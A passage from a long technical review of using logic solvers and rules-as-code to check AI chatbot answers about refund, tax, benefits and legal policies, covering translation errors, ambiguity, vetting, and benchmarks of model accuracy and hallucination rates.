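| Subject | Hard tasks | Direct | Program | Program, with examples | Models that did better with a program |
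|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 35 | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 | 5 of 8 |
| Baggage fees | 80 | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 8 of 8 |
| Tax, yes or no | 30 | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 | 1 of 8 |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 | 2 of 8 |
| Housing law | 78 | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 | 8 of 8 |

Programs helped most with baggage fees, which depend on explicit prices and limits. With a program and examples to follow, o3 reached 91%, compared with 38% when it answered directly. Without examples, seven of the eight models did worse on baggage fees with a program than without one. Direct answers were usually better on immigration appeals, where the outcome often depends on how an official weighs the evidence. On housing law, every model did better with a program, but none scored above 47, so even the best did no better than guessing. Some of the marked answers may also be faulty.

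The comparison puts the solver at a disadvantage in two ways. First, Dou and colleagues chose their hard tasks by having three models write Prolog for every task, keeping those on which at least one attempt failed, and then removing noisy cases by hand. This selects tasks that are hard to translate into Prolog but may not be hard to answer. Second, they counted programs that failed to run as wrong answers, although a company could pass those questions to a person. Some subjects also have as few as 28 tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

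Their error analysis is more useful for deciding whether to write the rules in advance. It covers hard tasks that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing law, over 90% of the failures came from applying the wrong rule, and vetted code that covered the right statutes could prevent most of these. In the tax calculations, 42 to 52% came from wrong facts, such as a person's filing status, which better code wouldn't fix.

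### Translating the rules once

Nair and colleagues had a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, translate each policy into a logic program once. Four weaker models then extracted the facts from the questions without seeing the policy. The researchers compared this with giving the same four models the full policy text in the prompt, with or without a worked example. The table shows accuracy in percent, using whichever of these two prompts did better.

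| Model | Baggage fees, prompt → logic | Income tax, prompt → logic | Basketball transfers, prompt → logic | Workplace conduct, prompt → logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38 → 100 | 10 → 31 | 25 → 48 | 95 → 96 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7 → 94 | 7 → 31 | 39 → 50 | 96 → 94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 → 97 | 3 → 31 | 32 → 49 | 96 → 97 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1 → 61 | 0 → 31 | 32 → 36 | 96 → 93 |

The striking baggage results held up when the researchers reworded the questions. The method also used fewer tokens, about 1,200 per baggage question instead of 11,700. Logic made no real difference on the workplace questions, which ask whether a situation is safe or unsafe under rules such as not working under the influence of alcohol. Once a model has decided that someone was drunk, a solver has no reasoning left to do.

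All four models scored 31% on tax. They differ a lot in ability, so the program probably limits the score, rather than the extraction of facts. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translated policies. A company with this problem could improve its results with every model by repairing one program, but switching to a better model wouldn't help until it had done so.

The baselines were weak, though. The prompted models' replies averaged about 65 tokens on baggage and under 30 on tax, which leaves little room to work through a calculation. The researchers also didn't report how well Opus 4.7 would have done by answering the questions itself. To compare their results with those of models that write a program for each question, they cite DeonticBench scores of up to 40% on baggage, but those scores are for the hard tasks and for programs written without examples. With examples,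 o3 scored 91% on the same tasks, which is much closer to the researchers' own results.

In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) applied a similar design to contract review at a company with 95 guidelines for non-disclosure agreements. Their system turns each guideline into a logical formula and a set of narrow true-or-false questions, such as whether the contract requires written information to carry a confidentiality mark. A language model answers the questions from the contract, and a solver applies the formula. They tested the system on five real contracts, which gave 475 decisions that the company's legal team had verified. All methods in the table used GPT-4.1.

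| Method | Accuracy in one run | Right in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the original guideline | 76.1% | 69.1% |
| Prompt with the guideline and a clarified rule | 84.4% | 79.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| Approving every clause | 86.5% | 86.5% |

Most decisions were "compliant", as the last row shows. Malik and colleagues put the share at roughly 70%, but their figures for approving everything imply 86.5%, which leaves 64 violations in total. PolicyGuard found about 81% of the violations, averaged over the contracts, and about 68% of its warnings were right. Plain prompting found 68% of the violations, and only 31% of its warnings were right. PolicyGuard is clearly better, but a lawyer who relied on it would still miss about one violation in five.

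Nearly half of the gain in accuracy came from rewriting the guidelines more precisely, which an organization can do without a solver. The rewriting improved stability much less. PolicyGuard gave the same decision in all ten runs for 97% of the guideline-contract pairs, because it used the language model only to answer narrow questions. The contracts and guidelines come from one company and are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

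Simpson and colleagues report a different kind of instability. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 68 scenarios under an invented law on spacecraft certification, with exceptions nested inside other exceptions. In March 2026 it got seven wrong, and it failed all ten further attempts at each of them. In April it got only one of the 68 wrong, although the model name was the same and no change had been announced. This result supports using better models as much as it supports using code. But a company that tests a rented model in March can't be sure it is running the same model in April, and the next unannounced change may make the answers worse.

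Simpson and colleagues' own engine scored 100% throughout, which means little because they marked it against its own encoding of the rules. The engine was also significantly more accurate than each of three leading models on nine existing legal tests with 949 cases, which is better evidence. However, Simpson and colleagues work for the company that makes the engine, and they chose the nine tests from a collection of 162.

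### Georgetown's experiments with benefits rules

Public benefits are a natural use for rules as code, because the rules are detailed and mistakes hurt people who have little money. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (Kennan, Garcia Guevara and Goodman, 2025) describes four experiments at Georgetown University on SNAP, the main US food-aid programme, and Medicaid, which covers health care for people on low incomes. The experiments used models from 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

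In the first test, ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o answered questions about eligibility in seven states. On a scale of 1 to 5, the answers averaged 4.1 to 4.3 for being current and specific to the state, but only 2.8 to 3.0 for completeness. When given the official manuals, GPT-4o answered accurately in most cases but still left out information. Average completeness for food aid ranged from 1.7 in Georgia to 3.2 in California. One answer listed being 53 to 59 years old and fit for employment among Georgia's conditions for food aid, apparently because the search had found a passage about a work programme. Two people who weren't experts in the states' policies did the scoring.

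GPT-4o was better at filling in a template of rules that people had prepared. It got none of the income and asset limits right from memory for the three states tested, but filled in almost everything correctly when given passages from the manuals. It failed on the length of Georgia's benefit approvals, for which the relevant text was missing from the document collection.

In the last experiment, GPT-4o wrote programs to decide whether a food-aid applicant in Georgia has to register for work. The Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* summary rates the program from a simple prompt as incorrect and the one from a detailed prompt as partially correct. A third approach went from a summary to an outline to code, but errors carried over from each step to the next, and the resulting program didn't run.

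Current models write much better code than earlier ones. One sign of this is Opus 4.7's baggage program, which supported 100% accuracy. Coverage still appears to be a problem, judging by the model's tax program.

### Who writes and maintains the code

Somebody still has to decide what the rules mean and update the code when the rules change. California's food-aid manual alone has 1,395 pages. One state official told the Georgetown team that updating the code in old systems was "a scramble".

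Some of the hardest rules to encode cover the switch from an old rule to a new one. Bae wrote a program that decides whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium enterprise, and compared its results with 10,901 yearly statements by listed companies. At first it agreed with 83 to 86% of them. The definition had changed in 2015, but a transitional provision outside the main text let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until March 2018. Adding this provision raised agreement to 89 to 90%. A shop has the same problem if it extends its limit from 21 to 30 days for orders placed after 1 March. For several weeks, the program needs both limits and the date of each order.

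Bae also found that the provision had two plausible readings. The companies' statements supported Bae's reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings gave different results, which is hardly conclusive. People who encode rules often disagree about how to read them. Bae cites a study in which legally trained coders encoded the Australian Copyright Act differently unless they had first agreed on key terms. A program will look better than it is if its author tests it against their own reading, so Bae recommends testing against independent records. An employer could do this by running its leave program on last year's requests and investigating every case where the result differs from the personnel department's decision.

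One advantage of code is that people can repair a single part of it. In PolicyGuard, one question was whether information had to carry a confidentiality mark "at the time of disclosure", which added a timing condition that the guideline wasn't meant to include. Reviewers changed the question and left the formula alone. In another rule, the answers to the questions were right but the formula combined them wrongly, so reviewers changed only the formula. With a long prompt, it is harder to know what else a small edit will affect.

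The code can also serve other purposes. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) encodes California's food-aid rules to check whether the explanations in official decisions are lawful. An agency that had already encoded its rules for a chatbot could use the same code to check its own decision letters.

Writing rules as code does not help when the rules depend on judgement. In a second case, Bae looked at German hospitals that perform too few operations of a given type. Whether they may keep performing them depends partly on whether insurers have "justified substantial doubts", which no program can settle. For an employer that gets only a few questions a week, writing and maintaining code may also cost more than it saves.

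### When the model gets a fact wrong

A program applies its rules exactly to whatever facts it receives. If the language model records a half-price lamp as full price, the program will wrongly grant a refund and cite the correct rule for full-price items. The explanation will look convincing to anyone who doesn't check the price.

Such errors are common enough to matter. In the tax study, GPT-5 got 9 of 100 cases wrong even though it had correct code for the statutes. In Nair and colleagues' baggage test, all four models used the same program, so the gap between GPT-OSS's 100% and Granite's 61% must come from differences in how well the models extracted the facts.

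To reduce extraction errors, the software can take the price and delivery date from the order record, so the model has fewer facts to extract. It can run the extraction twice and ask the customer when the results differ. It can also repeat the facts before it answers: "Your lamp works, you haven't used it, and you paid full price. Is that right?" Most customers can correct a mistake about their own lamp much more easily than one about the shop's rules.

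Confirmation works less well when a field depends on the policy's own definitions. A customer who plugged the lamp in once to test it may call it unused even if the shop considers it used. The programmer therefore has to decide what "used" means and explain it on the form. For each missing fact, the programmer also has to decide whether the program prompts the customer or uses a default, as Nair and colleagues' program does.

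If a policy needs only four or five facts, an ordinary web form can collect them without a language model. A chatbot is more useful when people don't know which facts matter or when their circumstances don't fit the form's options, but it is also most likely to record something wrongly in those cases.

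## The objection that the error moves into the translation

Wrongly recorded facts are one case of a more general problem. A solver proves things about formulas, and in most of these systems a language model writes the formulas. If the model mistranslates the policy or the answer, even a valid proof doesn't show that the answer given to the customer is correct. Clark and Katz (2026), who build such systems, acknowledge in *FOL-Proof* that translating into logic moves the risk of error to the translation step rather than removing it. *Law And Order* (2026), which is about tax law, adds that a program can run without errors and still encode a different rule from the statute.

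Sceptics think the error is also harder to find in the translation. Any employee can compare "8 weeks" in a chatbot's answer with the handbook, but few can read SMT-LIB, and a verdict like "Valid" gives them little reason to try.

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, present the objection as a dilemma about access policies, the files that set who may open what in a company's cloud account. They argue that existing tools can compile a complete and unambiguous specification without a language model, and that if the specification is ambiguous, there is nothing to check the model's interpretation against. This seems a little overstated, because checking a translation can be easier than writing a complete specification. A shop manager who can't write a complete refund policy may still see at once that a refund for a half-price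 lamp is wrong.

### Four gaps between a proof and a right answer

The objection covers four different problems. The examples use the invented leave policy, which requires 12 months' service and 8 weeks' notice.

| Gap | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated rule | The policy model requires 6 weeks' notice | "Yes" is Valid for someone who gives 7 weeks |
| Mistranslated answer | "10 days' notice" becomes *noticeWeeks* = 10 | "Yes" is Valid |
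| Several readings | "12 months' service" may or may not include an earlier job with the same employer | The verdict depends on the reading in the policy model |
| Outdated or silent policy | The employer now wants 10 weeks' notice, but the policy model still has 8 | "Yes" is Valid for someone who gives 9 weeks |

A mistranslated answer affects one conversation, while a mistranslated rule affects everyone it covers until somebody notices. Better language models should make both errors less common, but they can't do much about a handbook that is itself ambiguous or outdated.

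### How often models mistranslate

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested translation on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. The task was to decide whether a clause entails a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Five models answered directly and also translated the clause and the claim into logic for a solver. The table shows false approvals, which are claims that a method wrongly labelled as entailed, as a share of all cases.

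| Model | Right, direct | Right, solver | False approvals, direct | False approvals, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 74.5% | 20.6% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 45.3% | 12.3% | 1.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 60.3% | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 48.3% | 26.4% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 42.1% | 30.8% | 13.6% |

Four of the five models did worse with the solver, and Wang and colleagues call translation the main bottleneck. But most translation errors led to "neither", or apparently to code that gave no verdict, and these are safer failures for a checker than false approvals. The solver therefore produced far fewer false approvals with every model.

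The labels favour the solver, though, because the researchers relabelled the cases by strict logic, which changed 89 claims from entailed or contradicted to "neither". One clause, for example, covers all information disclosed "regardless of the way or form". Most lawyers would conclude that this includes spoken information, but a solver needs an extra premise that speaking is a way of disclosing. Two annotators agreed on only 81% of cases, and most of their disagreements were about whether a claim followed or needed an unstated assumption. The sample size is also unclear, because the paper gives 400, 500 and 610 in different places.

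Much lower scores in other studies come from small models, so they don't measure the best current translators. Hou and colleagues' distilled model, which has only 7 billion parameters, was right on its first attempt 44% of the time. Their table of translation scores includes no frontier model, and the percentages suggest that the test had just 96 items. Clark and Katz's three models, also small, correctly translated 66 to 74% of the sentences in three simple benchmarks, but only 23% of the longer sentences in a deliberately difficult one.

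### A second reading of the park policy

Even a perfect translator has to choose one reading when a text has several. In the park example from Amazon's paper, a senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot replies that this isn't enough. Bayless and colleagues treat the reply as unproven because a visitor who buys 15 credits can get in for $35.34. Their calculation taxes what the visitor spends, which is the cash plus the price of the credits.

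The policy only says that the tax applies to the "final expense". That could also mean the whole fee before credits, just as shops usually charge sales tax on the full price when a customer pays with a gift card. Suppose it does, and credits can cover at most half of that fee:

- The fee with the smaller discount is $38.125, and the 10% tax brings it to $41.94.
- Half of $38.125 is $19.06, so the visitor can use 15 credits, which leaves $26.94 to pay in cash.
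- The credits cost $9, so the visit costs $35.94.

Using fewer credits costs more, and using none costs $35.75, as before. The senior can't afford either, so "not enough" is right.

The difference comes from whether the credits reduce the tax. If they don't, fifteen credits save $6, but the smaller discount adds about $6.19 to the bill, including tax. Bayless and colleagues assume that the credits do reduce the tax. On that reading, the credits save $6.60 and are worth buying.

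The policy also says seniors "qualify" for the discount, which may mean they can decline it and avoid the $10 processing fee. It limits credits to half of the "final admission", which may include tax.

| Tax applies to | Credits cover up to half of | Senior discount | Cheapest visit | Is $35.40 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash plus cost of credits | Fee before tax | Automatic | $35.34 | Yes |
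| Full fee | Fee before tax | Automatic | $35.75 | No |
| Full fee | Fee before tax | Optional | $35.25 | Yes |
| Full fee | Fee with tax | Automatic | $33.94 | Yes |

If the policy model used the second row's reading, the solver would return Valid for "not enough". The two Claude judges that the paper marks as wrong would then have been right, although they never did the arithmetic. Amazon's cross-check wouldn't reveal the problem, because it compares translations of the question and answer, which are the same under every reading of the policy.

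Real laws cause similar disagreements. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine leading models turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions. A solver then searched pairs of trees for cases where the two gave different results. It found at least one such case in about half of the 304 pairs that were similar enough to compare.

One such case was a system, marketed to police forces, that infers people's race from their faces. Four models' trees classified it as a prohibited practice under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act and four didn't. They differed on whether the exception for law enforcement also requires the data to have been lawfully acquired. The European Commission's guidelines and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch disagree about the same clause, so a translator had no agreed reading to follow. Vernie and Grabmair deliberately chose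 complicated provisions and gave the models no guidelines or case law, so simpler texts such as refund policies should cause less disagreement.

### Open texture and outdated rules

An employer can list the readings of an ambiguous phrase and pick one. But in *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a kind of uncertainty that nobody can clear up in advance, which he called *open texture*. General words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly applies to cars, but it's unclear whether it applies to a child's electric toy car. People who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't imagine. When such a case comes up, someone has to weigh the interests at stake, such as quiet in the park against children's fun, and choose.

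The shop's refund policy has the same problem with "faulty". Suppose a smart lamp still lights up, but its owner can no longer dim it because the manufacturer has shut down the app. The policy has no rule for whether that is a fault. If the policy model has a true-or-false variable called *faulty*, a language model has to set it while translating the customer's message. The solver's proof that a refund is or isn't due then depends on a decision that nobody at the shop has made. The shop could instead define "faulty" as "doesn't light up", but Hart also warned that fixing a word's meaning in advance decides cases that no one has thought about.

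Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, argued that legal principles usually determine a right answer even in hard cases. The solver couldn't use those principles, because they aren't in the refund policy.

Hart didn't think all rules were like this. Rules are useful because most cases are clear, and a limit of 21 days has very little open texture. A sensible design would let the solver handle dates and prices and send doubtful uses of words like "faulty" to staff.

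Outdated rules are easier to deal with, provided someone tells the people who maintain the policy model about the change. Retranslating the whole document can introduce mistakes into rules that haven't changed. Vernie and Grabmair suggest using their method to compare a law before and after an amendment. A shop could compare its old and new policy models in the same way to check that results differ only in the cases it meant to change.

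### Agreement among several translations

The simplest automatic remedy is to translate several times and accept only what the translations agree on. Amazon's service uses three models to translate each question and answer. Bayless and colleagues measured the effect on 563 answers about policy documents, each checked three times against unvetted policy models.

| | One translation | Three must agree |
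|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved (of 1,131) | 317 | 169 |
| Wrong answers approved (of 558) | 27 | 10 |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 7.8% | 5.6% |

Requiring agreement prevented 17 false approvals but also turned 148 correct approvals into deferrals, about nine for each false approval prevented. Some of the remaining false approvals may come from errors in the policy models, which agreement about the answer can't correct.

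Agreement is also rare on difficult texts. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) compared formulas that four language-model translators wrote in a logic for events over time. All four formulas meant the same thing for 86.7% of the entries in a standard benchmark, which average 9 words, but for only 25.0% of the sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words. The researchers' own system shows the models concrete sequences of events on which their formulas disagree and asks them to revise. Its final formulas met a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness in 89 of the 106 laws that the researchers reviewed.

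Taking the most common translation instead of requiring agreement doesn't help much when the translators are weak. Hou and colleagues sampled ten translations per item from their small model and grouped the equivalent ones. The largest group was right 25.9% of the time, compared with 24.1% for a translation picked at random.

Translations can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) gives the example "Every student passed some exam". One formula can relate students to exams, another can use a single property for having passed an exam, and a third can add grades. A solver can't match these formulas without knowing how their vocabularies relate. Amazon's service largely avoids this problem because all three models must use the policy model's variables.

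Strong agreement among a model's formalizations can also hide a gap in the task description. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a programming task that involves checking whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word. The task doesn't specify what to do if the first word is empty. A model formalized the task through two different languages, and its attempts agreed strongly within each language, but in one of them the reading that matched the official solution was no longer dominant.

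Agreement between translators cannot reveal a mistake they all make. Suppose a British customer writes on 10 May that a full-price, unused lamp "arrived on 5/4", meaning 5 April. Three models that assume American dates will all record 4 May. The delivery then seems to be 6 days old instead of 35, and the check returns Valid with full confidence for a refund that the policy excludes.

Vernie and Grabmair found a real example in an EU directive on unfair contract terms. The directive says that a term drafted in advance counts as not individually negotiated, but it allows other terms to count too. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 both treated advance drafting as the definition. Comparing their two trees exposed a different error in Kimi's but not this one, because both trees shared it.

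### Translating back into English

Amrollahi and colleagues' round-trip test turns a formal rule into English and back into logic, and it can work with a single model. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on their 227 Texas rules. At first, 45 to 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the legal code. When a rule failed, a model judged which step had first lost the meaning and redid the work from there. After up to three repairs, 79 to 86% passed. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step. When Claude took over that task, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passed.

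To find out what passing means, one of the researchers read 25 of Claude's translations without seeing the test results.

| Round-trip test | Translations read | Faithful | One detail wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Failed | 11 | 8 | 3 |

None of the 25 translations seriously distorted its rule, which is encouraging for current models. The test itself looks less impressive, because rejecting every translation that failed it would have discarded eight good ones to catch three small errors. With so few rules, the difference between translations that passed and those that failed could also be chance.

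The test can also miss errors in the first translation, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge. If the first translation of the leave policy drops the notice period, the English version will read "An employee with 12 months' service may take leave". Translating that back gives the same incomplete formula. The rule then passes, because the solver compares the two formulas with each other and not with the original sentence.

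Comparing the English versions instead isn't reliable either. Vatsa and colleagues had models explain 587 access policies, rebuild each policy from its explanation, and then explain the rebuilt policy. For the reasoning models, the two explanations were at least 90% similar on average. Most of these models rebuilt an equivalent policy 86 to 94% of the time, but a Claude model apparently did so only 36% of the time. The models are now old, but the result shows that policies with similar explanations can still allow different things.

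No repair method worked for 26 of the Texas rules. The usual causes were exceptions, nested conditions, limits that depend on another value, and concepts missing from the vocabulary. The first three are very common in refund and benefits policies.

### Entailment graphs

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, make use of the fact that a formula can be wrong in two directions. A security rule that is too strict causes inconvenience, while one that is too loose lets an attacker in. Their method, developed at AWS, works like this:

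1. A language model writes several candidate formulas for the same sentence.
2. A solver arranges them in a graph from strict to loose. One formula is stricter than another if it admits only some of the cases that the other admits.
3. Starting from the strictest formulas, the search considers each looser neighbour. A language model judges whether the extra cases it admits still satisfy the original sentence.
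4. If the model says no, the search keeps the stricter formula.

A wrong "no" leaves a formula that is stricter than necessary. Only a wrong "yes" can make it too loose, as long as the starting formulas were strict enough.

One of their sentences requires logging for all "methods" in a part of a web service. Only three of the ten candidate formulas required at least one method to exist, which was the correct reading. The other seven accepted a service with no methods. The largest group of equivalent candidates, with four members, was among those seven, so a majority vote would have chosen a formula that lets violations through.

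The researchers tested the method on 64 security rules. All candidates were equivalent for 44 of them, and the published accuracy covers only the other 20. For these, they deployed compliant and non-compliant configurations on AWS to establish the right answer.

| Method | Right | Too strict | Too loose | No formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| A model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
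| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A model judges each candidate separately, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row suggests that most of the benefit comes from asking about small differences between formulas. The method still makes errors, however. In a larger test with 152 sentences, a model flagged 13 of the chosen formulas as suspect, and the researchers inspected those by hand. Three were too loose because of a wrong "yes", and in the other ten cases no candidate had been strict enough. Nobody inspected the other 139, which may contain more errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidates, judged the differences and flagged the suspects, so a single misreading could affect all three steps. The 44 rules with equivalent candidates have the same weakness, because each graph has only one formula and there is no other to compare it with.

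A formula that is too strict isn't safe for a refund policy, because a wrong "no" would count as Valid. But a second search in the same graph finds the strictest formula that the sentence guarantees. This formula may be looser than the intended rule, but it is never stricter. A shop could approve a "yes" only if the case meets the strict formula, approve a "no" only if the case fails the loose one, and send all other cases to staff. Acar and Goldweber haven't tested this use, but it would suit ambiguous rules like the park's tax.

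### Checking against a grammar

Clark and Katz judge the translation with a grammar and a solver rather than a language model. Their system analyses each sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of grammatical rules written by linguists, and derives the formulas that the grammar allows. "Every student read a book", for example, gives one formula in which all the students read the same book and another in which they may have read different ones. The solver then checks whether the language model's translation is equivalent to any of these formulas. If the system can't analyse the sentence fully, it gives no verdict.

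On 2,000 deliberately difficult sentences, half of them paired with a formula containing one error, the system was right every time. The best of the small language models tested as judges was right 74% of the time. When a reasoning program answered questions only if the system had certified every translated sentence, all its answers were correct, but it answered far fewer on two of the three benchmarks.

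| Benchmark | Questions | Answered and right, no check | Accuracy when it answered, no check | Answered with check, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 20,058 | 76.5% | 85.2% | 25.5% |
| RuleTaker | 19,021 | 85.3% | 88.4% | 70.2% |
| PrOntoQA | 9,000 | 51.1% | 98.6% | 56.7% |

These benchmarks use simple, artificial English. The system's logic has no arithmetic, so it currently can't express "at least 8 weeks' notice". Each new subject also needs its own settings, which the researchers prepared with a language model's help. A reading can also be grammatical but not what anyone means. In five cases, the system accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P". A grammar also doesn't define what a park means by "final expense".

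### Finding errors once and fixing them for good

Supporters of solvers reply that people can find errors in a policy model before the chatbot answers anyone, and that each correction then applies to every later question. A language model that reads the park policy afresh each time also has to interpret "final expense", and its interpretation may change from one answer to the next without notice.

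The best evidence for this reply is a small study by Bayless and colleagues. They compared two models of the airline Ryanair's refund policy, one unvetted and one that people had revised over several person-hours. The 62 test cases came from the policy's wording, a language model and three people, and the researchers set the correct verdicts by hand.

| | Before vetting | After vetting |
|---|---|---|
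| Right answers approved (of 44) | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong answers approved (of 18) | 2 | 0 |
| Soundness rate | 96.8% | 100% |
| Recall | 25% | 45.5% |

One of the errors concerned a passenger who was denied boarding by the airline on a flight that operated. The chatbot correctly said that the passenger could have a refund, but the service returned Impossible and listed two rules. One refused refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and the other granted refunds to anyone denied boarding. The policy opens with the general refusal and lists the exceptions much later, and the translation didn't link the two. A reviewer who sees the two rules side by side can easily tell that the exceptions need to be added to the first.

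The reviewers also found questions that only the airline could answer. The policy offers a refund after a delay of at least 5 hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it. It also leaves open what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it.

The improvement in recall is large, although the vetted version still failed to approve 24 of the 44 right answers. The 100% soundness rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because a checker that misses one wrong answer in ten would still catch all 18 about 15% of the time. Only about a third of the cases were held out of the vetting, and the paper doesn't report those results separately.

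The denied-boarding error was also unusually easy to find, because two rules conflicted. If the translation had left out the exception entirely, there would have been no conflict, and the service would have marked the right answer Invalid, citing a real sentence from the policy. To find an omission like that, someone has to compare the policy model with the document or test it on cases whose answers they already know.

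Whether reviewers notice the errors also depends on what they are shown. Vatsa and colleagues asked people to review changes to access policies, either in the raw code or with readable summaries of the requests that each version allowed. On the hardest part of the task, accuracy was 39% with the code and 93% with the summaries. Being able to inspect a policy model therefore isn't enough. Reviewers probably need summaries like these, or concrete cases like the ones Vernie and Grabmair generate for lawyers.

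Reviewers don't vet the translation of each new question and answer, which happens after they have finished. A misread date can therefore cause a false approval even if the policy model is perfect. Asking the customer to confirm the recorded facts, as in the rules-as-code designs, should catch that kind of mistake.

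## How often current models are wrong about rules and facts

A check is worth less when the answers are nearly always right. Checker B from the earlier example approves 55% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones. If 30% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, B blocks about one right answer for each wrong one. If only 2% are wrong, it blocks about 24 right answers for each wrong one. Supporters of better models could therefore make much of their case just by showing that unaided models rarely make mistakes.

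Models answer some questions from memory and others from text in the prompt. In the hardest cases, they have to find the rules and facts in a collection of files.

### Facts from memory

AA-Omniscience, the test of factual questions mentioned earlier, treats errors and refusals differently. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one costs a point, and declining earns nothing. The net score therefore runs from −100 to 100. The test also has a "hallucination rate":

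> hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out the right answers. A model that gets 90 questions right, gets 6 wrong and declines 4 has a hallucination rate of 60%, although only 6 of its 96 answers are wrong.

Three recent versions of Claude Fable show how the measures can diverge. The figures for the first two come from Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the test. Those for the third come from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a newer set of questions. The wrong-answer figures and Fable 5.2's hallucination rate are calculated from the published data.

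| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Old set | 65.4% | 22.0% | 43 | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Old set | 67.2% | 23.8% | 43 | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | New set | 79% | 12% | 67 | about 57% |

Fable 5.1 was slightly more accurate than Fable 5 but also guessed more. Its net score didn't change, as if it had answered 3.6 more questions per 100 and got half of them right. GPT-6 Astra improved mainly by guessing less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose only modestly.

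On the new questions, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Carbon gives wrong answers to at most about 4% of the questions, even if it gets none right, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. It also gets fewer right. Its net score is no higher than 64, so it answers at most about 65% correctly, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2. With a penalty of 9 points per error, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than a program that always declines. Carbon would score above zero if it got more than about 27% right. Neither model was told about such a penalty, and Fable 5.2 might have declined more often if it had been.

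Models have improved quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero when the test came out in November 2025. Fable 5.2 scores 67, even though the company has removed questions that had become too easy. Models do about equally well on the published questions and the private ones, so memorized answers probably don't explain the gains.

SimpleQA Verified, Google's cleaned-up, 1,000-question version of SimpleQA, can also separate errors from refusals. Google's score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. Out of 100 questions, a model that gets 60 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has percentages of 60% and 75%, for a score of 66.7. A model that answers all 100 and gets 65 right scores 65, so it ranks lower despite giving more right answers.

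The research group Epoch AI reports only the share of right answers, and since August it has told models "This is a guessing game, not a test". Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. With it, the average refusal rate among the models Epoch retested fell from 15% to under 1%, which shows how much one line in a prompt can change whether models decline to answer. Epoch's scores are now better for comparing knowledge, but a company can't use them to judge whether a model will admit ignorance.

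Developers' own figures need similar care. Fortune reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that OpenAI first gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% in its launch post, then changed it to 2% later that day. The figure for Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it made the fixes to give its best estimate of the available model's performance. Neither of Astra's figures is comparable with the 51% above, and a company that read only the words "hallucination rate" could misunderstand the figures.

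For policy questions, tests of a model's memory are most relevant when the search fails and the model has to guess or decline. They are much less useful for predicting how it answers when the policy is in the prompt.

### Rules and facts in the prompt

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to that situation. It gave models written rules and the facts of a case, and asked for a decision with reasons. The cases came from four existing collections, on whether a policy applies to someone, what a contract implies, how an official rule applies, and whether a basketball transaction is allowed. Some prompts contained only the relevant passages. For contracts and basketball, others added misleadingly similar passages or longer stretches of the original document. Six models each answered all 904 prompts 16 times.

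| Model | Right answers | Right answers with incomplete grounds |
|---|---|---|
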